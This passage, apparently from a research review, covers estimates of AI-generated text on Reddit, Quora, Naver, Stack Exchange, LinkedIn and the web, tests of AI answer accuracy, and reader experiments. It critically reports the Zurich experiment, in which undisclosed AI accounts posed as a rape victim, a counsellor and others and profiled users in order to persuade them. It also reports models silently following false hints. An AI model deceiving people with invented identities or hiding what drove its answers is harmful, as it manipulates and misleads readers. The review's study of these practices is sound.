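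The score in the advice subreddits moved 0.053 points towards AI, relative to the hobby subreddits. To turn this into a share of posts, the researchers divided it by the gap between the average scores of AI and human posts. With GPT-4o that gap was 2.48, so the AI share of posts rose 2.1 percentage points more in the advice subreddits than in the hobby subreddits. With GLM-5.2, the model that was hardest to detect, the gap was 1.56 and the extra rise was 3.4 points. Comments showed no extra rise. Because Fast-DetectGPT is weak on comments, the researchers scored them again with Binoculars, which did much better on replies from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (94% and 85% on the same measure), and again found no extra rise. Binoculars was less reliable on replies from DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2 (77% and 70%), so it could have missed a rise in text from models like those. The method also cannot give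 an absolute share, because if AI text had spread equally through both groups, the difference would be zero however much of it there was.

The much-quoted figure in Lambert's *15% of Reddit Posts are Likely AI-generated in 2025* has a weaker basis. Its publisher, Originality.ai, is another company that sells a detector. The company searched Reddit for 50 unrelated nouns and took at most ten posts of 50 words or more for each, 497 in all. Its detector flagged 73 of them, or 14.7%. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, which is more than the reported rise from 13% in 2024. This sample was not random, because the posts depended on the choice of nouns and on what the search tool returned. The figure is close to Pangram's 11.6% for top-level posts, so it may not be far off, but it doesn't cover comments, which make up most of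 what people write on Reddit.

### How AI comments fare in votes

Reddit separates good comments from bad ones mainly by votes, so it matters whether readers vote AI comments down. La Cava and colleagues examined the 102 combinations of subreddit and month that had at least 50 flagged and 50 unflagged comments. In each, they compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of the flagged comments with those of repeated random samples of unflagged ones.

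In 76 of the 102 cases, flagged and human comments showed no consistent difference in score. The flagged comments scored higher in 25 cases and lower in one, r/worldnews in June 2023. Ten of the 25 were months in r/relationship_advice, where the average effect size was 0.28, meaning that if you paired flagged and human comments at random, the flagged comment would score higher 28 percentage points more often than it would score lower.

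This is weak evidence that readers prefer AI comments. The researchers matched comments only by subreddit and month, and the flagged ones were longer. In the social support subreddits, flagged comments averaged 339 words, compared with 265 for the rest, and they may have received more votes just for being longer. Seven cases come from r/teenagers between April 2022 and May 2023, so they include text from before ChatGPT. It is safer to conclude that votes did not push AI comments down.

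Sun and colleagues found the opposite on Medium, a blogging platform. Articles that their classifier flagged as AI-generated received 69 likes on average, compared with 128 for the others, and about half as many comments. The gap persisted when they compared authors with similar numbers of followers. Medium readers choose which articles to open, often from writers they follow, so a low like count may reflect how many people saw an article as much as what they thought of it.

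### Question-and-answer sites

The classifier that found little AI text on Reddit found much more on Quora, a general Q&A site, where Sun and colleagues ran it on 245,131 answers. The flagged share was about 2% at the start of 2022, 15% in December 2022 and 39% in August 2023. It then fell to between 22% and 31% for most of 2024, and to about 20% that September and October. The paper's abstract mentions only the rise from 2% to 39%, which makes the peak look like the endpoint. False positives have little effect at these levels, since the classifier wrongly flagged 1.4% of human Quora answers and correcting for its errors leaves the peak at about 39%.

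Sun and colleagues suggest that Quora's own chatbot platform, Poe, launched in 2023, caused the rise, and that answers fell off once users found Poe disappointing. They did not test this, and a study from South Korea gives some reason to doubt it. *LLMs Killed Q&A Stars?* (Shin and Son, 2026) covers 1.46 million answers from late 2020 to September 2025 on Naver Knowledge iN, the country's most popular Q&A site. Shin and Son built a detector for the site and trained it on 50,000 Naver answers written before ChatGPT and 50,000 AI answers, some by nine models and some by Naver's own answer bot. In tests, it wrongly flagged just under 1% of human answers and missed 1.5% of AI ones.

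The detector flagged 5.2% of all the answers. That average understates the recent share, because most of the sample must predate 2023, and the detector flagged under 2% of answers from before then. The quarterly share peaked at 27% in the third quarter of 2023, the same quarter as Quora's peak, and has since moved between 8% and 21%. Poe cannot explain the rise and fall on Naver, a Korean site. A likelier cause is that many people tried posting ChatGPT answers when it was new and then stopped, perhaps because the answers earned them little or because the sites removed them. Newer models may also be harder to detect, but Shin and Son's training data included text from models as recent as August 2025, so this probably doesn't explain most of the fall on Naver.

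Askers on Naver seemed to like AI answers about as much as human ones. They chose 42.8% of the AI answers as the best answer, compared with 43.9% of the human ones, and votes were also similar. About 14% of the people posting AI answers had the site's expert badge, compared with 10% of those who wrote their own. Experts on Naver can sell consultations, and answering often helps to advertise them.

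For Stack Exchange, the most recent evidence is indirect. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) counts words instead of running a detector. Liu tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore", in 3.8 million answers on 170 sites from January 2019 to March 2024. The study left out Stack Overflow because it would have dominated the results. From the second quarter of 2023, the words were about 14% more common than their earlier trend predicted. To check that this was not ordinary drift, Liu made 1,000 random lists of other words that had been equally common. The largest rise for any of these lists was 7%.

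A 14% rise in these words could come from very different shares of AI-written answers, depending on how often AI uses the words, which varies with people's prompts. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human answers and, because of AI, now appears in 1.14% of all answers. If AI uses the word in 2% of its answers, AI would have to write 14% of all answers to produce that rise. If AI uses it in 5%, the share would be 3.5%, and if it uses it in 10%, only about 1.6%. Liu does not estimate a share. People may also have picked up the words from reading AI text.

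Liu's comparison between sites is more informative than the average across them. The telltale words rose by about 29% relative to ordinary words on the third of sites where users had edited answers least before ChatGPT, and didn't rise at all on the most edited third. The biggest increases were on small product and technology sites, such as those for the shopping software Magento and the cryptocurrency Monero, and there was no increase on Skeptics or Role-playing Games. The same pattern appeared among answers that nobody ever edited, so editors deleting the telltale words can't explain it. The increase was smaller where authors revised their own answers more often, perhaps because people with that habit had less use for a chatbot. Liu did not plan this analysis, though, and found the pattern by testing 15 characteristics of the sites.

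Liu's data also include only answers that had not been deleted. On the sites with the most programming questions, answers that disappeared between September 2023 and April 2024 had used the listed words nearly twice as often as those that remained. Too few disappeared in that period to change the results, but moderators had already deleted many answers before September 2023, and nobody can count those from the public data.

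### LinkedIn, Medium and X

The highest shares are on sites where people write under their own names and have something to promote. In Pangram's data, 30% of LinkedIn posts between 50 and 250 words and 41% of longer ones were fully AI-generated. LinkedIn made this easy by putting an AI writing tool in its post editor. Originality.ai put the figure for long LinkedIn posts at 53.7% in January 2026, according to PPC Land, but its sample came from 99 influential profiles.

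Pangram reports that a quarter of long posts on social media were fully AI-generated. LinkedIn supplied about a third of the posts in the data and 62% of those flagged, so the overall share would have been lower if the extension's users had spent less time on LinkedIn.

On Medium, Pangram classified 28% of shorter posts and 31% of longer ones as AI-generated. Sun and colleagues had found 37% in October 2024. The lower figures don't necessarily mean that AI use fell, because Sun and colleagues trained their detector to treat AI-polished articles as AI text, while Pangram's 31% excludes texts classified as mixed. The readers in Pangram's data may also have seen more articles by better-known authors, who use AI less. In a sample of 1,000 Medium authors with at least one flagged article, Sun and colleagues found that those with up to a thousand followers had the highest average share of AI articles,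 at 54%.

The difference between "fully AI" and "some AI" is largest for X's long articles. Pangram classified 24% of them as fully AI-generated and another 23% as mixed or AI-assisted, so its estimate of the AI share is either 24% or 47%, depending on whether mixed and AI-assisted articles are counted.

### The open web

Estimates for the rest of the web make the forum estimates easier to judge. Visokay and colleagues estimated the share of web pages that contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, using 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. They included pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text, and corrected for the detectors' errors. The share was about 24% in August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

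The share also varied with how many other important sites link to a page's domain. It was 11.6% on the most linked-to domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least linked-to, which include small businesses and personal pages. Adjusting for language, page length and type of domain hardly changed the gap. This matters for Q&A sites because people tend to find heavily linked sites, and figures for the web as a whole are a poor guide to those sites.

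The Pew Research Center found much less AI text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took 10,000 English pages from the same archive in July 2026 and ran Open Pangram on them. It flagged 10%.

The fair comparison for Pew's 10% is Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 32.8% for English-only pages. This makes the disagreement larger, because AI text is more common on English pages.

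Correcting for the detector's errors explains only a little of the gap. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of the .com pages in Pew's samples from before ChatGPT. If it catches 73% of AI text, the lower of the two figures from Visokay and colleagues' tests, correcting Pew's 10% for both errors raises it to about 12.5%.

Different definitions probably explain the rest of the gap. Pew counted pages with "significant signs" of AI writing or substantial editing. Visokay and colleagues counted any page with AI-generated or AI-edited text and used a more sensitive setting of Open Pangram, which flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022. The more sensitive setting catches more pages that AI only partly edited, but it also makes the estimate depend more on an accurate correction for false positives. The two teams also selected pages differently. Nobody has run both methods on the same pages, which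 would show how much each difference contributes.

Both estimates include pages too old to have been written with AI. Among the pages Pew's researchers examined that were published after ChatGPT's release, Open Pangram flagged over a third. Graphite, a marketing agency, looked only at new articles, blog posts and listicles, and found that about half were mainly AI-generated. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), that share had been flat for more than a year. AI's share of all pages can keep growing while its share of new pages stays flat, because new pages keep replacing or outnumbering old ones.

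### Why 1% and 40% can both be right

| Source | Period | Unit counted | Minimum length | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava and colleagues | 2022–2024 | Comments in 51 subreddits | 250 tokens | Fast-DetectGPT, threshold 0.99 | Highest month 1.3% in r/politics, 8.5% in r/teenagers |
| Sun and colleagues | Jan 2022–Jul 2024 | Reddit comments | – | Own classifier | 1.9–3.0% a month from March 2023 (about 1% after correction) |
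| Sun and colleagues | Jan 2022–Oct 2024 | Quora answers | – | Own classifier | 39% in August 2023, about 20% in autumn 2024 |
| Sun and colleagues | Jan 2022–Oct 2024 | Medium articles | – | Own classifier | 37% in October 2024 |
| Shin and Son | Late 2020–Sep 2025 | Answers on Naver Knowledge iN | – | Three detectors combined | 27% in mid-2023, 8–21% a quarter since |
| Pangram, in The Decoder | Apr–Jun 2026 | Reddit posts and replies seen by extension users | 50 words | Pangram 3.3 | 3% up to 250 words, 13% above |
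| Pangram, in The Decoder | Apr–Jun 2026 | LinkedIn posts seen by extension users | 50 words | Pangram 3.3 | 30% up to 250 words, 41% above |
| Lambert | 2025 | 497 Reddit posts found by noun search | 50 words | Originality.ai | 14.7% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Aug 2026 | Web pages in all languages | 500 characters | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Jul 2026 | English web pages | – | Open Pangram | 10% |

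The figures in the table vary by a factor of about forty, and much of that variation is within single studies that used the same detector throughout. Pangram's detector found AI text in 11.6% of Reddit's top-level posts and about 2% of its replies. On X, it found that 9% of shorter posts and 29% of longer ones were fully AI-generated. Sun and colleagues' classifier flagged twice as large a share of Quora answers in August 2023 as in autumn 2024. At the peak, the share it flagged on Quora was about fifteen times the share of Reddit comments. Pew's estimate more than tripled when the researchers left out old pages.

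"1% of Reddit comments" and "41% of long LinkedIn posts" don't conflict, because they describe different kinds of text. The mistake is to apply a figure beyond the text it measured, such as treating 15% of a small sample of Reddit posts as "15% of Reddit", or Quora's share in its highest month as the share on Q&A sites today. For a site that nobody has studied, the estimate that best matches its type of text and date is a better guide than an average across sites, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

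### What nobody has counted

Most comments are too short for these studies to include. Even with Ibrahim and Zaki's low minimum of 200 characters, only 44% of comments in the advice subreddits and 27% in the hobby subreddits were long enough in 2024–25. The Reddit figures therefore all leave out one-line replies, including any that bots post to build up karma.

None of the studies covers private groups, such as Discord servers, closed Facebook groups and company chat channels. Researchers usually can't collect that text, and Pangram's extension data cover only the five public platforms. People may use AI more in private groups because no outside moderators are watching, or less because members know one another.

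These estimates only partly cover AI-assisted text. Pangram reports it as a separate category, while Sun et al. and Visokay et al. count at least some of it as AI text. No study has asked a random sample of posters how they wrote their posts. That would be the most direct check on the detectors, although posters have reasons not to answer honestly.

The figures for Q&A sites are also old. The Quora series ends in October 2024. Liu's Stack Exchange data end in March 2024, leave out Stack Overflow and don't include an estimate of the AI-generated share. Naver's series runs to September 2025, but it covers one Korean site that has its own answer bot and paid experts. Models have become much better since these data were collected, and many people who would once have asked on these sites now ask a chatbot, so the share in 2026 could be well above or below the last measurement.

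## Tests of accuracy: AI answers to real forum questions

Counts of AI text on a site don't measure its accuracy, so researchers test accuracy separately by having a model answer questions that people posted on a real site and comparing its answers with a reference. The reference may be an expert's assessment of each AI answer, the accepted answer, or a reply from a qualified person on the site. Real questions are messier than exam questions because askers leave out details and often misunderstand their own problem.

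"Error rate" means different things in different tests. Some graders fail an answer for one false sentence, while others pass any answer that would have solved the problem. Grading by hand is slow, so most of the recent tests use a language model as the grader, which also makes mistakes. The best evidence of progress therefore comes from tests that give older and newer models the same questions.

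### ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known test, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They balanced the sample between popular and obscure questions, and between those asked before and after ChatGPT's release. Two of them labelled the answers sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted answers and other sources such as official documentation. This took about 216 hours. They found at least one error in 52% of the answers.

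That standard is strict, since one misused term made an answer incorrect, but many of the errors were serious. The most common kind was conceptual, meaning that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. One asker's web page did not show its file upload area, and the human answer was to add an id to a field in the page's code. ChatGPT instead explained how to set file paths and find files on the computer. Of the errors in its code, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were wrong or invented library functions, and only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer reports at once.

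ChatGPT did worse on subjects that its training data probably covered less. It made errors on 58% of the questions posted after its release, compared with 47% of the older ones, and on 58% of the least viewed questions, compared with 45% of the most viewed.

The same team tested whether readers noticed the errors. Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, compared a ChatGPT answer and a human answer to the same question without being told which was which. They could run the code and search the documentation, but could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They failed to spot incorrect answers 39% of the time, even though they correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time.

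Seven of the twelve said that clear, thorough explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching errors in answers about it, but a test with twelve people could easily miss one. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong. That share is less striking given that ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly.

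Another 2023 study, *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?*, also found ChatGPT's answers worse than those of human answerers on Stack Overflow, in every aspect of quality it covered.

Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024), in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, compared GPT-3.5 with the smallest version of Meta's downloadable LLaMA 2 on 768 Stack Overflow questions. They measured how similar each answer was in meaning to the accepted answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.64 and LLaMA 0.62, and the researchers concluded that both were fairly reliable.

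The study's own examples show why similarity is a poor substitute for correctness. One asker wanted the keys in a table whose values were empty. LLaMA's code returned the empty values instead, yet the answer scored 0.72. Another asker wanted a feature that PowerBI did not have. ChatGPT correctly replied that this was impossible and suggested alternatives, but scored 0.10. The researchers also asked the models to rate the similarity, but the two models' ratings agreed no better than chance. The study therefore gives no error rate for either model.

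### Newer models on programming questions

Models have improved a good deal on self-contained questions. On *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), which tests factual knowledge of programming but doesn't use forum posts, GPT-4o got 47% of the questions right and GPT-5 (2025) got 63%. On questions like those on Stack Overflow, *CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) put the accuracy of recent models at 70% to 83%. That implies 17% to 30% of answers were wrong, compared with about half for GPT-3.5. Some of the difference may come from grading, because Kabir and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contained a single false statement.

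The researchers contrasted the 70% to 83% range with their own test, which uses requests for help posted on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The model could read the project's files and run commands. A second model played the asker, and a third graded the conversation. To count as correct, an answer had to meet every need the original asker had expressed, and it had to work when the grader could run it.

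Scores were much lower on questions about a particular project, and progress on self-contained questions had not carried over to them. The best model in the main test, GPT-4.1 mini, solved 29% of the requests from long-established projects and 16% of those from projects created after November 2024. The researchers also tested three successive versions of Claude Sonnet on 149 requests that human graders had checked. Version 3.7 solved 12 of them, and versions 4 and 4.5 solved 18 each.

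Partial credit can hide how rarely an answer is entirely right. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 each earned about 68% of the available credit. But Claude Opus 4 earned full credit in all three attempts on two questions, and GPT-5 on at most one.

The newest models in these tests date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Many chatbots can also search the web before answering, which most of these tests did not allow. The results probably overstate how often the best models of late 2026 are wrong.

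### Health and law

The closest equivalent in medicine is *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026), which uses r/AskDocs, a subreddit where moderators verify the credentials of doctors who answer. It contains 238 conversations in which a doctor answered the patient's first question and every follow-up, 948 questions in all. GPT-4o graded the AI answers. To be fully correct, an answer had to match the doctor's explanation, advice and level of urgency, include any warnings the doctor gave, and add nothing false.

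GPT-5's answers were fully correct for 41% of the questions, partly correct for 48% and wrong for 11%, compared with 19%, 70% and 12% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was fully correct more than twice as often, but wrong almost as often. The partly correct answers left out a warning or an important recommendation, reassured the patient too much, or were too general to act on, and some of them could harm a patient.

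Scores also fell as the conversations went on, with GPT-5 averaging 75 out of 100 on the first question and 59 on the third. The researchers tried replacing the model's earlier replies with the doctor's, to see whether its own mistakes had misled it, but GPT-5 did even worse. They concluded that follow-up questions are harder in themselves. The grading may also suit follow-ups less well, because some are little more than a thank-you, and the model then has to guess what the doctor chose to add. The first-question score is more relevant to somebody pasting a single answer into a thread.

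Such results can vary considerably with the grader. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians graded answers to one set of diagnostic cases and gave an average score of 74%. GPT-5 gave the same answers 59% using the same scoring guide, while Gemini matched the physicians. Munnangi and Savage have not yet checked the grades GPT-4o gave against doctors' ratings, so the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is better evidence than either model's exact score.

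| Test | Questions | Models | Who graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | 517 from Stack Overflow | GPT-3.5 | Researchers | 52% of answers had an error |
| *CodeSimpleQA* | Programming facts | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | – | 53% and 37% wrong |
| Kim, Garg and colleagues | 149 help requests from GitHub | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 | Language model | 8%, 12% and 12% solved |
| Munnangi and Savage | 948 from r/AskDocs | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | GPT-4o, using doctors' replies | 12% and 11% wrong, 19% and 41% fully correct |

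There seems to be no comparable test on legal forum questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models invented information in 58% to 88% of their answers about federal court cases, but the best model in that study was GPT-4. The paper focuses mainly on people without lawyers, who describe their problems in everyday terms and may start from a popular misconception. It argues that the most likely bad outcome is that the model bases its answer on that misconception.

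### Which questions still go wrong

Models do worse on questions about recent software. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on 482 Stack Overflow questions linked to Java projects. Language models graded the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 6.97 on questions posted before its training data ended and 5.97 on later ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell from 6.59 to 5.44.

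Part of the reason is that the models had memorized some accepted answers and repeated them almost word for word. This earns a high score but does not help with a question that nobody has answered yet. *StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024) deals with this by keeping a separate set of the newest Stack Overflow questions. Scores on new questions matter more for judging AI text on forums, since people mostly answer questions that are still open.

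Software also changes after a model is trained. Kim, Garg and colleagues generated 50 artificial projects that used software versions from before the models' training data ended. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 74% of the requests about these projects, compared with 11% of those about real, recent projects. The researchers attribute most of the gap to software changes since training. But the artificial projects also had better documentation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of age.

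Other questions depend on facts that exist in only one place. One GitHub user asked how to change a program's port numbers, and a good answer depended on knowing that the project had hard-coded one of them. Similarly, Alebachew and colleagues noticed, without a systematic count, that models did well on how to use a well-documented tool and badly on how to configure several tools to work together. Medical questions have the same difficulty, since a forum post seldom contains everything a doctor would ask about. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports serious safety issues but predicts that models will match physicians once they have the same information.

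A wrong guess in a question can harm an AI answer more than a missing fact can. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added a false hint about the correct option to 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. With the hint, they chose the wrong option it named 74% to 85% of the time, and GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. The effect on forum questions is probably smaller, because a guess such as "I think it's the router" is weaker than a hint that presents an answer as correct.

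None of these tests covers questions about personal experience, such as what it is like to live with a particular illness or move to a particular town. Such questions have no reference answer to grade against, and a model has no experience of its own to report. Kabir and colleagues found some evidence that experience distinguishes human answers even in programming. Five of their twelve participants said they recognised human answers by tips that only experience could teach. The human answers also used more risk-related words, which the researchers interpreted as more frequent warnings about side effects.

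### Why posted answers have a different error rate

In a test, researchers count every answer that the model produces. On a site, people decide which answers to post, so the error rate among posted answers depends on how they choose. If *e* is the model's error rate, *w* the share of its wrong answers that people post, and *r* the share of its right answers that they post, then:

share of posted answers that are wrong = *e* × *w* / (*e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *r*)

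If posters caught errors in GPT-3.5's answers at the same rate as the participants in Kabir and colleagues' study, they would post 39% of the wrong answers. Assuming for simplicity that they posted all of the right ones, an error rate of 52% would make about 30% of the posted answers wrong (0.203 / (0.203 + 0.48)). With a newer model that errs 20% of the time, the same checking would reduce the share to 9%. If posters pasted answers without reading them, the share would be 52% for GPT-3.5 and 20% for the newer model.

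A programmer can run code before posting it, but someone answering a medical or legal question usually has no quick way to test the advice. The participants in the study were also looking for errors, while many people who post answers are not.

The choice of question can raise the error rate, because GPT-3.5 did worst on new or obscure questions. Users who want points have more to gain from answering these than from answering a popular question that already has ten good answers.

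The results also depend on the model tested. Kabir and colleagues tested the free version of ChatGPT because far more people used it than the paid one. People still post answers from free or outdated models, and answers pasted in 2023 stay online with their original errors unless somebody corrects or removes them.

Corrections are uncommon even for human answers. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that users had updated only about a fifth of the answers known to be obsolete. People who paste an answer they don't understand are probably even less likely to fix it, because they can't judge a reader's objection. Liu found that AI-style vocabulary rose less on sites where authors revised their own answers more often, which fits this but is only indirect evidence.

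AI answers should be compared with human answers, which also contain errors. Zhang and colleagues estimated that 58% of the obsolete answers they studied were already out of date when posted. Most of the accuracy tests use human answers as the reference, so they cannot measure how often the human answers were wrong.

### Votes, acceptance, length and deletion

Since expert grading is expensive, many studies of real sites use votes, acceptance, length or deletion as a stand-in for correctness. But votes partly reflect who wrote the answer. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users were more likely to upvote people with high reputation, whatever the quality of the post. Votes also build up over time, so an early answer has an advantage over a better one posted a week later.

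Acceptance records only the asker's choice, and other judges often choose differently. Amendola and colleagues had several language models pick the best answer to Stack Overflow questions, and the models agreed with the accepted answer between 47% and 68% of the time. Questions in the study's main datasets had a little over two answers each, so random picks would have matched nearly half the time. The accepted answer may still be right when a model disagrees, since two answers can both work, and even the best model's picks matched those of human raters only 76% of the time. Still, the disagreement makes acceptance weak evidence about which answer is better.

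Askers on Naver chose AI answers as the best answer about as often as human ones, which shows that askers were satisfied but not that the answers were equally accurate. Changes in votes after a site bans AI text don't establish accuracy either.

An answer's length is even less useful for judging its accuracy. In the r/AskDocs test, the doctors' replies averaged 62 words and GPT-5's 386. Longer GPT-5 answers scored no better than shorter ones, and longer GPT-4o answers scored slightly worse.

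Moderators delete posts that break the rules, including rules against AI text, and authors delete their own posts. A high deletion rate for AI answers may therefore show only that moderators recognised them as AI-generated.

Suppose someone asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list without changing the order. A user pastes in a chatbot's answer, which converts the list to a set and back and explains in four neat paragraphs why sets are fast. Python sets don't preserve order, but the asker tries the code on 1, 1, 2, 3, gets 1, 2, 3, and accepts the answer. Other readers test it on similar numbers and upvote it. Then somebody uses it on a list of customer names, and the names come out in an order that can change each time the program runs.

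An incorrect AI answer can rate as excellent by votes, acceptance and length. If a moderator later deletes it for sounding like ChatGPT, the deletion will be the only measure that counts against it. But the deletion is not evidence of the mistake, because the moderator would have deleted a correct answer written in the same style.

To measure the accuracy of undisclosed AI answers directly, experts would need to check AI and human answers from the same threads without knowing who wrote them. They would have to repeat the check over several years, because both the models and the people using them change. The hardest part would be finding the undisclosed AI answers, since a detector would miss many of those that users had edited. No audit of this kind appears to exist, so nobody knows what share of the undisclosed AI answers on any Q&A site is wrong, or whether that share is falling.

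## Experiments on readers: trust, persuasion and the quality of discussion

Even without errors, AI text may change readers' opinions or their trust in the writer, and people may enjoy a discussion less if they suspect that chatbots wrote part of it. Most experiments on these effects used paid participants who knew they were in a study, often on a website built for the experiment. The best-known exception took place on Reddit, among users who did not know they were being studied.

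### The r/changemyview experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has almost four million users, people post opinions for others to challenge and award a "delta" to any reply that convinces them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with posters without telling them the accounts were AI.

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software discarded any post that required knowledge from after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the community-aligned condition, the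 replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes after the post went up. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
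|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalised and generic rates are too close to tell apart, so profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the design, brought no measurable gain.

The gap between AI and human comments is harder to interpret. The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, leaving 478. Even if none of the AI comments on the deleted posts had earned a delta, the generic and personalised rates would fall only to about 8%, still well above the human rate. The human rate is also an average over everyone who replied, however little effort they made. The draft's comparison with individual users is fairer. Among users who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year, the generic AI comments would have ranked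 in the 98th percentile.

The bigger problem is that the AI accounts claimed false identities. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the subreddit's moderators listed several, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to code the 1,532 AI comments that the moderators later released. It found that 43% claimed an identity for the account, such as a profession or a background, 65% appealed to personal experience, and about three-quarters cited outside sources. Earlier studies had found that most human comments on the subreddit make no claim to authority, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare AI and human comments from the same threads.

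The delta rates therefore reflect the combined effect of the arguments and the invented life stories. A person who made up a suitable past for every thread might also do better than the average commenter. Deltas show only that a poster conceded something in the thread, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted.

According to the draft, no user ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments, which earned over 10,000 karma. Reddit, however, removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, and the moderators reported that the removals were for breaking its terms of service. The removals don't establish that Reddit recognised the text as AI-written, since it can also see how accounts behave.

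### The rules broken and the response

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The subreddit bans undisclosed AI text, and the researchers admitted breaking this rule. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the subreddit without involving anyone who had not consented. A moderator also told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), that the false identities broke Reddit's site-wide rule against misleading impersonation.

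The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, a university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from the "values based arguments" that the committee had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again. The instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data."

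At first the university defended publication. Its ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator but told the moderators that the risks were minimal, that the project had produced important insights and that the commission had no legal power to stop publication. Reddit banned all the accounts involved. Ben Lee, the company's chief legal officer, condemned the experiment as "deeply wrong", both morally and legally, and announced formal legal demands.

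The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes an apology in which the researchers wrote that the community's disappointment had made them regret the discomfort they caused. They permanently stopped using the data. It is unclear how much the legal threat influenced them. Because they did not publish, the results never went through peer review, and the draft is the only account of them.

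### AI writing aids in group discussions

Most people who use AI on a forum want help with a comment. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested how that help affects a conversation. They put 680 Americans in groups of five and had each group hold three ten-minute discussions on a Reddit-like site. The topics were cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income.

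Each group worked in one of five conditions. The control groups had no AI, and the others each had one tool based on GPT-4o:

- a chat assistant in a sidebar
- suggested conversation starters
- feedback on draft comments
- ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral

People with any of the four tools wrote longer comments, and those with the chat assistant averaged 29 words, against 19 in the control groups. Conversation starters made participation more equal within groups, and comments written with them were more likely to get a reply. People with the chat assistant also became more inclined to think AI would lead them to join online discussions.

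The tools did not clearly benefit readers. Participants rated one another's comments as less informative and lower in quality in the chat and conversation-starter groups than in the control groups, and all four tools led to more "dislike" reactions. Møller and colleagues report that people also rated the replies to their own comments lower in every AI condition except the one with ready-made replies. However, in a regression that also accounted for age, politics and other characteristics, only the drop for conversation starters, 0.29 points on a five-point scale, was clearly different from zero.

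The tools also made the discussions seem less authentic. Participants in the control groups suspected 14% of the others of using AI. Those in the AI groups suspected between 38% and 44%, and many described the comments as generic or robotic. Their suspicion was reasonable, since between 64% and 94% of participants had used their group's tool at least once. But they knew a tool was available because they had one themselves, so the experiment can't separate suspicion based on the writing from suspicion based on that knowledge.

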